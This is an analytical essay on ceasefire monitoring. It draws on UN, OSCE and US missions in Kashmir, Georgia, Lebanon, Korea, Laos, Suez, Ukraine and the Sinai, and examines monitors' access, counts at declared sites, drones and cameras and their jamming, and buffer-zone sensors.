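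In Kashmir and Georgia, one side has long restricted monitors or kept them out. The UN Military Observer Group in India and Pakistan (UNMOGIP) has watched the ceasefire line in Kashmir since 1949. India has held since 1972 that a bilateral agreement with Pakistan made the observers redundant. It stopped filing complaints with them and restricts what they do on its side, while Pakistan still files complaints and takes them to the line. The European Union Monitoring Mission (EUMM) has been in Georgia since October 2008 with a mandate for the whole country, but Russia and the authorities in Abkhazia and South Ossetia have never let it into those two regions.

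Access to one side is useful. Georgia agreed in 2009 to limit its troops and heavy weapons near the boundary lines, and because the EU monitors can check this, they can contradict a false claim that Georgia is massing forces for an attack. They can check claims about Russian forces across the line only by what they see from their own side. As a result, the party that cooperates has more of its violations exposed. The SMM had the same bias to a lesser degree, and Friedrich and Mackiewicz criticise the mission for dwelling too much on the areas that Ukraine controlled.

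The UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL) had soldiers, armoured vehicles and a clear rule to check. From 2006 the Security Council barred all weapons between the Israeli border and the Litani river except those of the Lebanese state and the UN. Hezbollah kept many of its weapons in houses, sheds and tunnels, and UNIFIL could not search private property without the Lebanese authorities, who rarely cooperated. In December 2018 Israel exposed a tunnel that ran under the border from beneath a concrete factory in Kafr Kila. UNIFIL confirmed the tunnel existed but could not get into the factory.

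Better wording in UNIFIL's mandate did not improve its access. In August 2022 the Security Council stated that UNIFIL needed nobody's permission to carry out its tasks and could patrol on its own. Hezbollah denounced the change, and that December gunmen killed an Irish peacekeeper, Seán Rooney, when his vehicle left the usual route. Access improved only after Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah in the war of 2024. Within six months of that November's ceasefire, UNIFIL had found more than 200 arms caches.

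By then the United States and Israel were arguing that UNIFIL had failed. Much of the case against it rested on weapons it had not been free to look for. In August 2025 the Security Council extended its mandate for the last time, to 31 December 2026, and gave it a year after that to withdraw.

### What makes access hold

Precise wording is the easiest remedy, but it does little by itself, as Ukraine and Lebanon both show. It does more when the guards who meet the monitors are ordered to follow it. In April 2017 the Ukrainian army issued instructions on how to treat monitors, including at weapons sites, and the armed groups published similar ones that August. Over the following year, restrictions on checking the withdrawal of weapons fell by about half, from 247 to 125. Only 25 of the 125 were on the government side. The two sides had similar instructions, so the difference must come largely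 from whether commanders wanted their men to follow them.

When access has a deadline, the host can't use waiting for a superior's approval as an excuse for delay. In the Stockholm Document of 1986, 35 states from both sides of the Cold War agreed that any of them could demand to inspect another's military activities. The host had to reply within 24 hours and let the inspectors in within 36 hours of the request, and it had no right to refuse. American officers used the procedure in August 1987 to inspect a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Each state could also inspect the others, which gave all of them a reason to allow inspections. A monitoring mission can't offer the same incentive because it has no territory for the other side to inspect.

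An outside guarantor can fill that gap if both parties need its goodwill, as Egypt and Israel needed US goodwill in the Sinai. The SMM had no such backer on the ground and appealed to officers of the two armies in the conflict.

Monitors or their backers can also punish a party for refusing access. In August 1996 Bosnian Serb officers kept NATO inspectors out of their headquarters at Han Pijesak, but gave way within days when NATO threatened force. NATO was not a weak monitor, since it had tens of thousands of troops in Bosnia. For Ukraine, Friedrich and Mackiewicz suggest tying ceasefire compliance to economic sanctions that would return automatically once violations passed an agreed threshold. Under the Minsk rules, a blocked patrol would count towards that threshold. An unarmed monitor could then bring sanctions closer by reporting the blocked patrol, but the party under threat would have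 a strong motive to get rid of the monitor.

That motive is the main argument against insisting on access. In November 2005, the Security Council threatened Eritrea with sanctions unless it lifted the helicopter ban. Eritrea kept the ban and ordered UNMEE's American, Canadian, European and Russian staff to leave within ten days. SCEEUS regards the SMM's persistence as perhaps its most important accomplishment and believes that its presence probably prevented escalations and atrocities. Friedrich and Mackiewicz, by contrast, argue that any future mission would be "rather pointless" without access to all the territory that matters.

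Both positions seem too strong. The SMM's reports were useful despite thousands of restrictions because they recorded where monitors could not go. The observers at Gukovo and Donetsk did harm because people could mistake their presence for coverage of the border. A mission can reasonably accept a closed road for years if it keeps trying to use it and publishes the result. It should consider leaving once its presence misleads people more than its reports inform them.

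SCEEUS also argued in 2021 that tighter restrictions on the SMM, or its expulsion, would give early warning of violence. There were signs of tightening, including blockades of the SMM's forward bases, which the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *OSCE PA Special Representative on Eastern Europe decries restrictions placed on monitors* condemns. But the 57 restrictions in the fortnight to 12 December 2021, all but two of them in areas outside government control, come to about eight for every hundred patrols at that year's average pace, compared with about seven in the first half of 2020. The rate of restrictions ten weeks before the invasion was therefore close to the rate in a period that no invasion followed.

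## Counting at declared sites and checkpoints

Monitors who cannot go everywhere can watch a few places that the parties have named. Each party declares its forces, the stores where it will keep its weapons or the routes it will use to move them. Monitors record what they find there at the start as a baseline, then return later to count again and compare. If a party has declared 40 howitzers in four depots and monitors find 33, the party must account for the other seven.

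Two officers with a notebook can check a depot in a morning, so counting suits a small mission. But it covers only the weapons a party declares. A party that owns 60 howitzers and declares 40 will pass every inspection as long as it leaves those 40 in place. The guerrillas in El Salvador kept part of their arsenal off their lists.

### Ten ports of entry in Korea

The armistice that halted the Korean War in July 1953 let both sides replace worn-out weapons only piece for piece and soldiers only man for man. Replacements had to come through ten ports of entry, five on each side, and the commanders had to report what arrived and left. Jonsson (2006), in *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*, describes how the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was to check these reports. Ten inspection teams lived at the ports, which included harbours, airfields and railway stations. Ten mobile teams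 waited at Panmunjom, on the line between the armies, to investigate alleged violations elsewhere. The UN Command had nominated Sweden and Switzerland to the commission, and North Korea and China had nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. Each pair of countries supplied half the officers.

In the North, the teams had to give two hours' notice and could not see original documents. They checked the transports the North Koreans announced against figures the North Koreans supplied. At Manpo they inspected about four trains a week, and the contents always matched the figures exactly. This was hardly evidence of compliance, since a violator would also have made sure that they matched. Sven Grafström, the head of the Swedish delegation, described an inspection at Sinuiju, on the Chinese border, in November 1953. A party of about 30, including interpreters and liaison officers, toured two railway stations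 and saw boxes of apples at one and scrap metal at the other.

James Lee, a former adviser to the UN Command, wrote that there was strong evidence that North Korea had brought in weapons and military aircraft by other routes. Lee had worked for the opposing side, but the North's own reports also looked incomplete. In 1956 the UN Command pointed out that it had filed 1,969 reports on combat material, while the North had filed 162, none of which mentioned aircraft. The gap suggests underreporting but doesn't prove it, because a side that imports less has less to report.

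The mobile teams could inspect elsewhere, but only if the commission's members agreed to send them. In October 1953 the UN Command asked for an inspection of Uiju airfield, where it believed North Korea had smuggled in jet fighters in crates. The Polish and Czechoslovak members at first refused, which delayed the visit. The team eventually inspected the airfield but not its surroundings, and found no crates. It still had to establish whether the fighters at the base had arrived before or after the armistice. The Swiss member asked for the flight log, but the base commander refused to show it. The Czechoslovaks then proposed reporting that the aircraft had been there during the war. The Swedes and Swiss would not sign, so the commission sent no report. A list of the aircraft at Uiju on armistice day would have settled the question.

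The UN Command obstructed inspections too. From April 1954 it also stopped showing inspectors original documents at its ports. Real (2023), in *Schlussbericht des Chefs der schweizerischen NNSC-Delegation, Minister Real*, the Swiss delegation head's final report for 1956, describes massive restrictions in the southern ports, where the Command wanted inspectors to look from a helicopter instead of on the ground. In the North, the Poles and Czechoslovaks insisted on inspecting every announced transport in person, while teams in the South often checked small movements from the paperwork alone. Real suspected the Poles and Czechoslovaks of gathering evidence that inspection worked better in the North, which is what anyone would have concluded from the number of inspections.

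On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced it was suspending the inspections in the South, and that June the commission withdrew its teams from both sides. The commission still received both sides' reports but no longer had its own counts to compare with them. In June 1957 the Command also suspended the limit on new weapons, a few weeks after the United States announced it would bring atomic warheads to South Korea.

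Fred Iklé, an American scholar whom Jonsson quotes, said Americans had come to see the commission as "worse than useless", because it could not stop the North's build-up but inhibited the American response. Jonsson replies that the commission still helped to keep the peace after the inspections ended. That may be true, but it supports having neutral officers at Panmunjom rather than counting at the ports. Even with the counts, US officials found the North's violations difficult to prove when they discussed dropping the weapons limit in 1955.

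### Fifteen soldiers at the checkpoints in Laos

In July 1962, 14 countries agreed in Geneva that Laos would be neutral and that foreign troops would leave by 7 October. A commission of Indians, Canadians and Poles posted teams at checkpoints to count the troops as they left. By late September the teams had been able to observe only 15 North Vietnamese leaving, according to *Short-Run Outlook for the Laotian Coalition Government* (1962), a US intelligence estimate. Its analysts believed that substantial numbers remained. The Government of Canada's *International Commission for Supervision and Control* puts the North Vietnamese force that stayed at more than 7,000.

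The American analysts thought the checkpoints had also missed some North Vietnamese troops who withdrew covertly, and they did not expect to know by the deadline how many had gone. Without a figure for the original force, the count could not show how many remained. Fifteen departures would have meant full compliance if the force had numbered 15, but almost none if it had numbered 7,000.

The commission had little chance to look beyond the checkpoints. Benson's *The Unraveling of the 1962 Geneva Accords* explains that the Pathet Lao, the Laotian communist movement allied with North Vietnam, admitted inspectors to its territory only with prior approval and under severe restrictions. The Polish delegate blocked permanent teams at the most sensitive places. Canada suggested surprise visits by mobile teams, but the Indian and Polish representatives impeded those too. Meanwhile, the Pathet Lao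 let North Vietnam use the town of Tchepone as a major depot on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the North's supply route to the war in South Vietnam, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of July 19*.

An earlier commission had monitored Laos in the 1950s with fewer than 100 people. The Government of Canada estimates that it would have needed several thousand to make sure that no foreign troops entered. That would have meant watching every route all the time. Surprise visits would have needed far fewer people, but they would only have made infiltration risky.

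### The missing baseline at Suez

Egypt and Israel agreed to stop shooting across the Suez Canal for 90 days from 22:00 GMT on 7 August 1970. They also agreed to a standstill, under which neither side would bring in or build new military installations within 50 kilometres of the ceasefire line. Each side would verify the standstill by its own means, and the United States, which had brokered the deal, sent reconnaissance aircraft. The Americans had far better cameras than any observer mission, but in the first days they knew much less than Egypt about where Egypt's missiles had been.

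Egypt had spent months moving anti-aircraft missiles towards the canal while Israel bombed the sites. The number of sites in the future standstill zone rose from 19 at the end of March to about 80 at the end of July. The CIA's *The Arab-Israeli Ceasefire of 1970* (1973), a declassified study, concludes that a last rush almost certainly continued through the night the ceasefire began. Israel protested the next day. The Americans could not confirm or refute the charge because they had no picture of the zone at the moment of the deadline.

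Senior US officials met on 28 July to plan the verification but did not discuss a baseline. Time magazine reported that intelligence experts had urged flights ten days before the ceasefire, but that disputes over which aircraft to use and talks with allied governments caused delays. The first U-2 spy plane flew on 9 August, but its photographs were useless because the sun was in its camera. The first useful flight came almost three days after the ceasefire began, so a new missile site in its photographs could date from the last hours before the deadline or from the days after it.

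On 19 August the US government announced that its evidence of movement after the deadline was "not conclusive", in a statement that appears in the notes to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Interests Section*. That day it also sent Egypt its first protest, over three minor violations. The Egyptians took advantage of inexact coordinates and replied that they had visited the spots and found nothing. Later they said that new concrete was only an addition to existing positions, and that missiles newly visible in the zone had been hidden there since before the ceasefire. Egypt's foreign minister argued that Egypt could move missile batteries between sites because the agreement allowed the "rotation" of forces, but the State Department rejected this reading.

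Israel could not prove its case either. JTA's *Israel Displays Photographic Evidence of Egyptian Missile Movement* reports that an Israeli colonel showed reporters aerial photographs but said the world would have to take their dates on faith. Even the two allies' counts from before the ceasefire differed by about ten sites. According to Time, the Americans measured the zone from the canal's western bank and the Israelis from the middle of the shipping channel.

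The evidence improved once the Americans had usable August photographs for comparison. These supported at least seven of the violations Israel had alleged for that month. The number of missile sites rose from 79 on 28 July to 152 on 15 October, and the number that analysts judged probably operational rose from about 20 in late August to around 70. For some sites, the Americans could now show earlier photographs of the same spot empty. Egypt's story of hidden missiles became hard to believe, but nobody could disprove it, because the Pentagon's intelligence agency pointed out that the zone's 3,000 square miles had plenty of warehouses and hangars where missiles could have been hidden.

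By then it was too late to reverse the build-up. The first large-scale violations began between 3 and 13 September. The CIA study suggests that Egypt may have taken the slow American response as a sign that it could go further, but Egypt may equally have planned to do so all along.

The study recommends starting inspections early enough to record a baseline before an agreement takes effect. This is good advice for missile silos, which take months to build, but it would not have been enough at Suez. The prospect of a freeze gave Egypt a reason to hurry, and missiles were moving so fast on the last evening before it that even a baseline a few hours old would have been wrong. The study also considers limiting the total number of weapons in a zone instead of freezing their positions. The exact hour would matter less, but monitors would have to check the party's opening declaration.

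### Heavy weapons in storage in Ukraine

Without full figures from the parties, the SMM relied on its own inventories of the weapons in storage, including serial numbers if the guards let monitors read them. If a recorded gun was gone when monitors returned, that alone counted as a finding.

In April 2015 monitors revisited six sites of the Russian-backed groups in Donetsk region. All the recorded weapons were in place at three sites and none were at two, according to UNIAN's *OSCE says withdrawn militant weapons missing from storage, spots Ukrainian weapons moving*. At the sixth, the number and type of weapons matched the records, but guards prevented the monitors from checking serial numbers. In May, Interfax (2015) reported that seven howitzers and six rocket launchers were missing from three of the five Ukrainian army sites the monitors had revisited. Because the monitors had seen the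 weapons there themselves, neither side could plausibly claim, as Egypt had, that nothing had changed since the start.

One howitzer looks much like another, so without serial numbers a party could send a gun to the front and put a different one in its place, or show the same gun at two sites. According to the OSCE's report of 3 December 2015, the Ukrainian military and the Luhansk groups had by then given the mission inventories with serial numbers, but the Donetsk groups had not. The OSCE's later complaint that the parties had not supplied baseline information is therefore too sweeping unless it means complete information. An inventory helps monitors notice when a listed gun disappears, but it does not reveal guns that the party left off the list.

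Monitors also learned from the condition of the weapons. At the Donetsk groups' sites that day, they found six howitzers and four anti-tank guns, eight of them with fresh mud on their wheels. Three of the howitzers were hitched to trucks and loaded with ammunition. A simple count would have shown ten guns in storage, although most had probably moved recently and some looked ready to leave. Frequent visits make such movements harder to hide. By September 2020, monitors could report that two weapons were "again missing" from storage in Luhansk region and that a third was missing for the first time, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM records not withdrawn multiple launch rocket systems in occupied Donbas* (2020).

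A gun missing from storage may be at the front, on a training ground or in a repair shop, so the mission also looked outside the storage sites. Ukrinform's *OSCE observes almost 200 weapons outside designated storage areas in occupied Donbas* (2020) cites one daily report of 193 such weapons, all in training areas. They were far enough from the front to comply with the withdrawal lines, but inspectors who visited only the storage sites would have missed them.

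When the mission could not check whether a party had complied, it did not assume that it had. In October 2015 it set criteria for permanent storage sites, and it listed weapons kept elsewhere under the category "could not be verified as withdrawn". UNIAN's *OSCE spots six Gvozdika howitzers in DPR-controlled areas* (2017) quotes this category. Alexander Hug, the mission's deputy head, summed up the policy as "no access – no verification", according to the Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *OSCE SMM*.

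In *The Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine in Its Second Year*, Neukirch calls the verification work "hugely successful" because it showed that neither side had fully kept its promises. The work was better at showing violations than at showing compliance. The mission had no units of specialist arms inspectors, and in 2015 its daily satellite analysis covered only about 120 square kilometres of the conflict zone. It also kept the locations of weapons stores out of its public reports because the other side could have used them for military purposes. Outsiders therefore had to trust the monitors' comparisons.

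### Watching the undeclared routes

Monitors can use a count to judge a party's overall compliance if they have a baseline that does not depend on the party's word, and if someone also watches the places and routes the party did not declare. The watch on undeclared places and routes need not be complete. Once a party has agreed to keep all its heavy guns in named depots, a single heavy gun anywhere else is a violation, and monitors can prove it without knowing how many the party owns.

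Random checks might have told inspectors more in Korea. Grafström thought that effective control would take at least a hundred or so inspection sites on each side instead of five. Suppose that weapons could enter the North at a hundred places, and that five mobile teams had checked five of those places each day, chosen at random and without notice. Any one shipment would have had a 5% chance of meeting a team. But a build-up takes many shipments, and if 20 had arrived on different days, there would have been a 64% chance that a team would meet at least one. If the teams had still seen nothing, someone who had put the chance of such a build-up at 50% should have lowered it to 26%. The fixed teams' counts would have left it at 50%, because a violator could avoid their ports.

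Ground sensors, which the United States later used in the Sinai, can watch a known road without a team there. If there are a hundred possible routes, random visits cost less than sensors, but they work only if the monitored party and its allies cannot veto them or learn of them in advance. The commission in Korea had ten mobile teams for visits outside the ports. It used four of them in 1953 and then cut the total to six.

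## Drones and cameras within the parties' reach in Ukraine

The SMM's patrols did not go out at night, kept to paved roads after April 2017 and turned round when guards told them to. Drones and cameras had none of these limits, and the mission came to rely on them more than any ceasefire mission had before. But they operated within range of the soldiers they filmed, who could shoot at them, dazzle them with lasers or jam the signals they needed.

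### What the equipment could see

The OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine flew its first drone on 23 October 2014, seven months after the mission was created. Giardullo, Dorn and Stodilka (2020), in *Technological Innovation in the OSCE*, report that six days earlier Germany, France, Italy and Russia had offered military drones. The mission declined and chose commercial drones that it controlled itself. Few would have seen a Russian drone as neutral. In September 2014 the Minsk signatories had agreed on a no-fly zone at least 30 kilometres wide along the contact line, with an exception for the mission's drones.

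The smallest drones were hobby quadcopters with a range of three to five kilometres. Monitors carried them in their vehicles, so a patrol that reached a minefield could at least use one to look over it. From November 2015 monitors also flew mid-range drones, with a range of 15 to 30 kilometres. These needed soft ground to land on, and Wittkowsky points out in the Global Observatory's *Human or Machine?* (2021) that such ground in the conflict zone might contain mines. By 2019 the mission had more than 50 short- and mid-range drones.

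The long-range drone was an unmanned helicopter with a range of 160 kilometres. It was the only model with an infrared camera, which let it work at night. A contractor's staff flew it and operated the camera, usually with a monitor beside them telling them where to look. It could reach the Russian border, where guards were sending patrols away within minutes. In August and October 2018 it filmed vehicles entering and leaving Ukraine on a dirt road with no border post. One was a truck carrying an armoured personnel carrier. The mission released some of the footage, which got more than 350,000 views.

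The mission installed its first fixed camera in January 2016 in Shyrokyne, a village on the front line, and had 27 by 2021. The cameras stood on mounts about six metres tall at crossing points, in the three areas from which both sides had promised to pull back their troops, and at places where fighting was frequent. They worked day and night and sent their recordings by encrypted satellite link to Kyiv, where staff at a technical centre watched the live feeds around the clock from 2018. Most needed a generator, and the mission could not install one without security guarantees from the parties.

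Two other tools mattered less. The mission tried acoustic sensors, which are meant to locate where a shot came from, but Giardullo and colleagues found no clear success. The mission also had satellite images from June 2015, mainly for areas where it could not send monitors.

### Why machines supplied most of the record

The mission kept separate records of ceasefire violations, mostly explosions and gunfire, and of heavy weapons in places where the Minsk agreements banned them. Most of the observations in both records eventually came from machines. The table shows how the mission found the banned weapons in the third quarter of 2019, according to Giardullo and colleagues.

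| Means | Reach | Share of weapons found |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range drone | 160 km, day and night | 44% |
| Patrols | paved roads, by day | 34% |
| Short-range drones | 3–5 km | 14% |
| Aerial and satellite images | areas closed to monitors | 7% |
| Mid-range drones | 15–30 km | 0.4% |

In the same three months the mission recorded more than 50,000 ceasefire violations, about 60 per cent of them at night. Cameras and other devices recorded most of the night-time violations. Before the mission had enough of these devices, it missed much of the fighting. In a July 2016 headline, the New York Times accused the monitors of keeping "bankers' hours". The Global Observatory reported that by 2021 technical systems were recording most violations.

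A camera also gives more precise evidence than a listener. In the daily report of 10 December 2019, monitors recorded hearing more than a hundred violations and had to list the weapon for some of them as "not known". A recording shows when a shot was fired, and other people can check it.

Like the patrols' counts, these figures are a poor guide to the amount of fighting, since each new camera raised the total even if nobody fired more often. Technical staff sometimes extracted hundreds of clips of violations a day from the video. Aly Verjee and Valerie Sticher, who have both studied the mission at length, warn in The Loop's *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine* (2025) that monitors with good sensors are tempted to follow every shot, which does little to show how serious a violation was.

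Nearly half of the weapons record depended on a handful of long-range drones, so the parties could prevent much of the mission's monitoring by bringing down a few of them.

### Jamming, gunfire and lasers

Soldiers began interfering with the drones early. Giardullo and colleagues cite a count from August 2016 of almost two shooting or jamming incidents a week. A jammer sends out radio noise that drowns out the signals a drone uses to receive commands or find its position by GPS. A drone that loses these signals may drift off course or crash. Wittkowsky reports that jamming was more common than shooting and repeatedly caused crash landings. The smaller drones were more exposed to both because they flew lower.

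The long-range flights stopped in 2016, and the mission had no long-range drones for more than 18 months, until 28 March 2018. The first drones could not fly in fog or frost, and the parties had shot down several. The supplier ended the contract because the risk was too high, and negotiating a new one took a long time. For the last 11 months of the gap, the mission's patrols also kept to paved roads, so it lost its view of the areas behind the front from the ground as well as from the air.

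The parties interfered with the remaining equipment too. In February 2017 men seized a small drone at gunpoint. That year someone destroyed a newly installed camera with small-arms fire. In October 2017 the mission announced that the Luhansk armed group had used a laser to blind the mission's camera at Stanytsia Luhanska.

Attacks on the long-range drones resumed almost as soon as the flights did. In June 2018 someone fired surface-to-air missiles at one, and the mission published the video. Between 27 October 2018 and 18 April 2019 the mission lost three of the drones to gunfire, missiles or jamming. Radio Free Europe reported that the first of these had just spotted a Russian missile system when it was lost. In 2021 the mission encountered GPS interference on 62.5 per cent of its long-range flights.

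Forces on both sides of the line shot at drones, according to *Analysis for Peace* (Dorn and Giardullo, 2020). Long-range drones were also expensive, taking up almost 17 per cent of the mission's budget in 2016. Contractors at first bore the whole cost of lost aircraft, but the mission later had to share the risk.

### Better observation, much the same behaviour

Sticher and Verjee (2023), in *Do Eyes in the Sky Ensure Peace on the Ground?*, asked whether this extra observation made the parties comply. They describe three ways it might. Like other forms of monitoring, sensors could change the parties' incentives by making violations harder to hide, and could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. A party could also signal that it meant to comply by accepting the sensors and not interfering with them, which would be harder for a party planning to cheat.

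They then looked for these effects in the SMM's work before the 2022 invasion, using interviews with people who knew the mission. They found that technology had let the mission see more but had barely changed how the parties behaved. In his later dissertation, Verjee attributes this to the technology's limited legitimacy, practical problems accessing the data, and the parties' skill at adapting. He adds that even sophisticated tools may achieve little if outsiders cannot or will not act on the findings.

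That last reason probably matters most for incentives. Drones raised the chance of detection in Ukraine but not the penalty, and without a penalty only certain detection deters. Verjee argued in 2022 that the mission suffered because it could not say who was responsible for violations and nobody responded to them.

Signalling worked no better. Both sides had accepted the drones in writing at Minsk, but they gave up little by doing so because they could still jam the drones. Leaving the drones alone would have been a more convincing signal, but neither side did so consistently.

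Most of the shooting was probably deliberate or routine rather than accidental, since 50,000 violations in a quarter is more than 500 a day. Film might have settled a dispute if the violation had been a single stray shell.

The sensors' effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same war without them. The gap in long-range drone flights allows a rough comparison, since recorded violations fell in 2018, the year the flights resumed. But many other things also changed that year, and the long-range drones were mainly useful for finding weapons, not for counting shots. Because the war went on under the cameras for six years, it is reasonable to conclude that they had little effect, though some commanders may have kept howitzers in storage because a drone might have seen them.

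### Whether sensors cause new violations

In a separate article, part of his dissertation, Verjee argues that remote sensing can also provoke violations. He bases the argument on 52 interviews and written exchanges with former monitors and on research into how people resist surveillance, such as speed cameras. He proposes four mechanisms, each of which seems to fit at least one incident in the mission's record.

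First, a commander who wanted to obstruct the mission could reasonably expect less trouble for attacking its machines than for attacking its people. After the medic Joseph Stone died, the chair of the OSCE called for a thorough investigation, and the organisation brought in an independent commission to carry it out. When soldiers shot down a drone, the contractor lost an aircraft.

The second mechanism is testing, in which a party attacks a sensor to learn how much the monitors can detect and how they will react. Testing could explain the shooting of the new camera in 2017 and the attacks on long-range drones soon after they returned in 2018, but the soldiers may just not have wanted to be filmed, which would explain the attacks equally well.

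Third, sensors may make human witnesses count for less. Once a mission has video of some violations, a party can dismiss others because the mission has only a monitor's word for them. Kemp, writing for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, shares this concern and advises against ranking technical evidence above human reports. In 2018 the mission turned some field monitors' posts into technical ones. That shows what the mission valued, but not that the parties took its patrols less seriously as a result.

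Finally, monitoring may teach the parties something of military use. If a report lists the guns a drone found under the trees, the side that hid them learns which hiding places don't work. The parties may not have needed the reports to learn this. A Ukrainian officer told Dorn in 2017 of concerns that they were secretly watching the drones' video feeds. Giardullo and colleagues also suggest that Russia used eastern Ukraine to test its electronic warfare equipment, in which case the mission's drones gave Russian operators extra targets to practise on.

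Interviews are useful for finding such mechanisms but provide weak evidence for them. The soldiers who fired at a camera and the officers who gave the order could say why, but Verjee spoke to former monitors, who saw the damage and had to guess at the motive. He could not check their accounts against the mission's internal files, which the OSCE keeps closed. Some practitioners who disliked his earlier criticism were reluctant to talk to him, so the sample may lean towards people who shared his doubts. He presents the study as theory-building and leaves later research to establish how common such violations are and how much they matter.

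If shooting at a camera counts as a violation, installing cameras makes a new kind of violation possible, so the first mechanism is true almost by definition. It matters more whether these attacks add to other violence or replace it. A soldier who shoots at a drone instead of threatening a patrol has broken the ceasefire in a less dangerous way. Human monitors can also prompt violations, as Kemp notes, drawing on Sticher and Verjee's work.

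Verjee's claim would be much stronger if shooting at targets other than the sensors rose where the mission installed a camera, but not at similar places without one. That comparison is hard to make because the mission put cameras where fighting was already heavy, and it could not count night-time shooting at a site before it had a camera there.

### The case for sensors

Supporters of sensors mostly accept that technology did not stop the fighting in Ukraine, and argue mainly that it helps monitors learn more. Hug, the mission's former deputy head, reviews the Ukrainian experience in *Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification and the Use of Technology* (2024). He asks whether information from machines is more trustworthy than that from people, and what technology can do when the parties have little will to stop fighting. Kemp draws on the book to argue that sensors raise the chance of detecting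 violations, let monitors see deep behind the front and help protect them from charges of bias.

Hug is more hopeful than Sticher and Verjee that parties who feel watched will hold back. But Kemp also quotes him as warning that more information does not automatically bring more compliance unless the parties have agreed on how to assign responsibility and follow up. So both sides of the debate would expect sensors to deter little in a ceasefire like the one in Ukraine, where violators faced few consequences.

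Giardullo and colleagues give three reasons for using the technology: it works at night, it spares monitors some of the danger, and it reaches places that guards or fighting have closed off. Safety alone would justify some of it. Flying a quadcopter over a minefield risks a few thousand euros at most, while sending monitors there can get them killed, as the mission knew after Stone's death.

Images can also make a finding harder to deny, as Dorn and Giardullo argue in *Analysis for Peace*. Russia could more easily have dismissed a written report of the border crossings than the film of trucks on the dirt road. But the mission seldom published its images. Its chief monitor decided case by case what to release, and footage from the fixed cameras hardly ever appeared. Giardullo and colleagues complain that, despite many flights a day, the mission had released only one detailed three-dimensional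 film of damaged villages, which showed that both armies had placed weapons close to people's homes.

A larger store of footage also needs protection. Kemp warns that a party could hack into the data to hide its own violations or discredit the other side, and recommends digital watermarks and a record of everyone who has handled each file. Without these safeguards, a party could dismiss an embarrassing video as fake.

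All of these writers want to keep human monitors. Sensors can't negotiate a repair to a water main or ask a villager what happened last night. Wittkowsky found that patrols with civilian specialists were better at getting people to talk than patrols of former soldiers, who tended to do the minimum a task required. Kemp thinks the SMM's experience is only a limited guide to a future ceasefire, since the technology has advanced rapidly. Russia and Ukraine are also much better at disabling drones than they were in 2021.

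The SMM's weapons count and its record of what happened at night are evidence that sensors can provide useful information. But the parties could choose when to interfere with the sensors, which is a harder problem. If they interfered most where they had most to hide, the surviving footage would make them look better than they were.

### What interference reveals

Like refusals at a checkpoint, attacks on sensors are evidence, though some kinds tell monitors more than others.

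Lasers are probably the most telling form of interference, because someone has to aim one at the lens, and a unit with nothing to hide has little reason to do so. Popular Science's *The past and future of the drones that monitored ceasefires in Ukraine* observes that blinding a camera itself reveals something about what is going on around it. Monitors learn when and roughly where to look, though not what the soldiers are hiding, and they can send a drone or, in the morning, a patrol.

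Jamming is harder to interpret because a complying army has a good reason to do it. A jammer that protects a trench from enemy drones will also disrupt a monitor's drone, and its operator may not know or care whose drone it is. The high rate of interference in 2021 is therefore weaker evidence of violations than it seems. Suppose half of the mission's long-range flights passed over something forbidden. Even if the parties jammed all of those flights, they must also have jammed a quarter of the others to reach the overall rate of 62.5 per cent. One jammed flight would then multiply the odds of a violation by at most four. If jammers ran all day to keep enemy drones away, a jammed flight would barely change the odds.

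Monitors also find it harder to blame anyone for jamming than for a closed road, because a drone pilot sees only that the signal is lost. The mission counted interference with its equipment as a restriction on its movement. In the third quarter of 2019, 92 per cent of all restrictions were in areas outside government control, as were 80 per cent of the banned weapons it found. This is consistent with forces there jamming drones to hide weapons, but doesn't prove it. Because the mission met more obstruction in those areas, it may also have missed more weapons there.

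When a drone goes down just after filming a missile system, the timing raises the suspicion that someone wanted to stop it from filming more. In October 2018 the attack came too late to keep the sighting secret, but it stopped the drone from following the missile system and left the mission one aircraft short for later flights. If jamming forces a drone to turn back early, monitors should treat the ground it did not reach as unobserved rather than clear.

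Some of Kemp's proposals for a future ceasefire would make interference easier to interpret. The parties would pull their jammers and air defences back until they could no longer threaten drones in the buffer zone, reserve certain radio channels for the monitors, and agree that any attack on monitoring equipment is a violation. The monitors' drones would carry distinctive markings and transponders, so soldiers could hardly claim to have mistaken them for enemy drones. A complying party would then have few reasons to jam a flight, so jamming would be much stronger evidence against whoever did it. To identify the responsible party, Kemp suggests placing radio receivers along the edge of the zone to log unauthorised signals. Both armies would have to consent to the receivers, and soldiers could shoot at them as they shot at the cameras.

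## Sensors the parties agreed to or could not reach

The soldiers who jammed the SMM's drones had the means and often a reason to do so. A mission can try to remove the reason by using sensors that both parties want to keep working, as the United States did in the Sinai desert from 1976. Or it can remove the means by putting its instruments out of soldiers' reach. Seismologists tried a version of this in 2022, when they located explosions across northern Ukraine with instruments built to detect nuclear tests.

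### American sensors in the Sinai

In 1975, two years after its war with Egypt, Israel agreed to withdraw its troops from part of the Sinai, including the Giddi and Mitla passes. These were the only feasible tank routes between the Suez Canal and the interior of the peninsula, according to *Camels not deterred by surveillance*, a December 1976 newspaper report by Torgerson. Israel feared a surprise attack and would not leave without some form of early warning. The passes therefore became part of a buffer zone under UN troops. Each side ran one surveillance station there, and up to 200 American civilians watched the passes.

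According to *Sensors in the Sinai* (Vannoni, 1998), the Americans placed 200 to 300 sensors, mostly around the four entrances to the passes. Most were seismic and could detect a vehicle up to 500 metres away or a person up to 50 metres away. Technicians set them in rows of three at right angles to the road, so heavier vehicles set off sensors farther from the road. They later added microphones that switched on after three seismic signals within 20 seconds, cables under the road that responded to weight, and pairs of infrared beams that showed which way something was moving. At three of the entrances, two operators read the signals off paper strips and looked for the cause with a telescope or a night-vision scope. If they saw a violation, their report could reach both governments and the UN within five minutes.

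The operators were essential because the sensors went off about 200 times a day, almost always for innocent reasons. About 6,000 authorised vehicles entered the sensor fields each month, and camels and gazelles could look like people on the strips.

Between February 1976 and January 1980 the mission reported 90 violations, or about two a month. It attributed 67 to Israel and two to Egypt. Unidentified aircraft accounted for another 19, and unidentified people for the remaining two. All were fairly minor, and a joint commission of the parties under a UN chairman settled them. The eastern sensors stood right next to the Israeli zone, the western ones stood well away from the Egyptian zone, and the lines were poorly marked at first, so the totals do not show that Israel was the worse offender.

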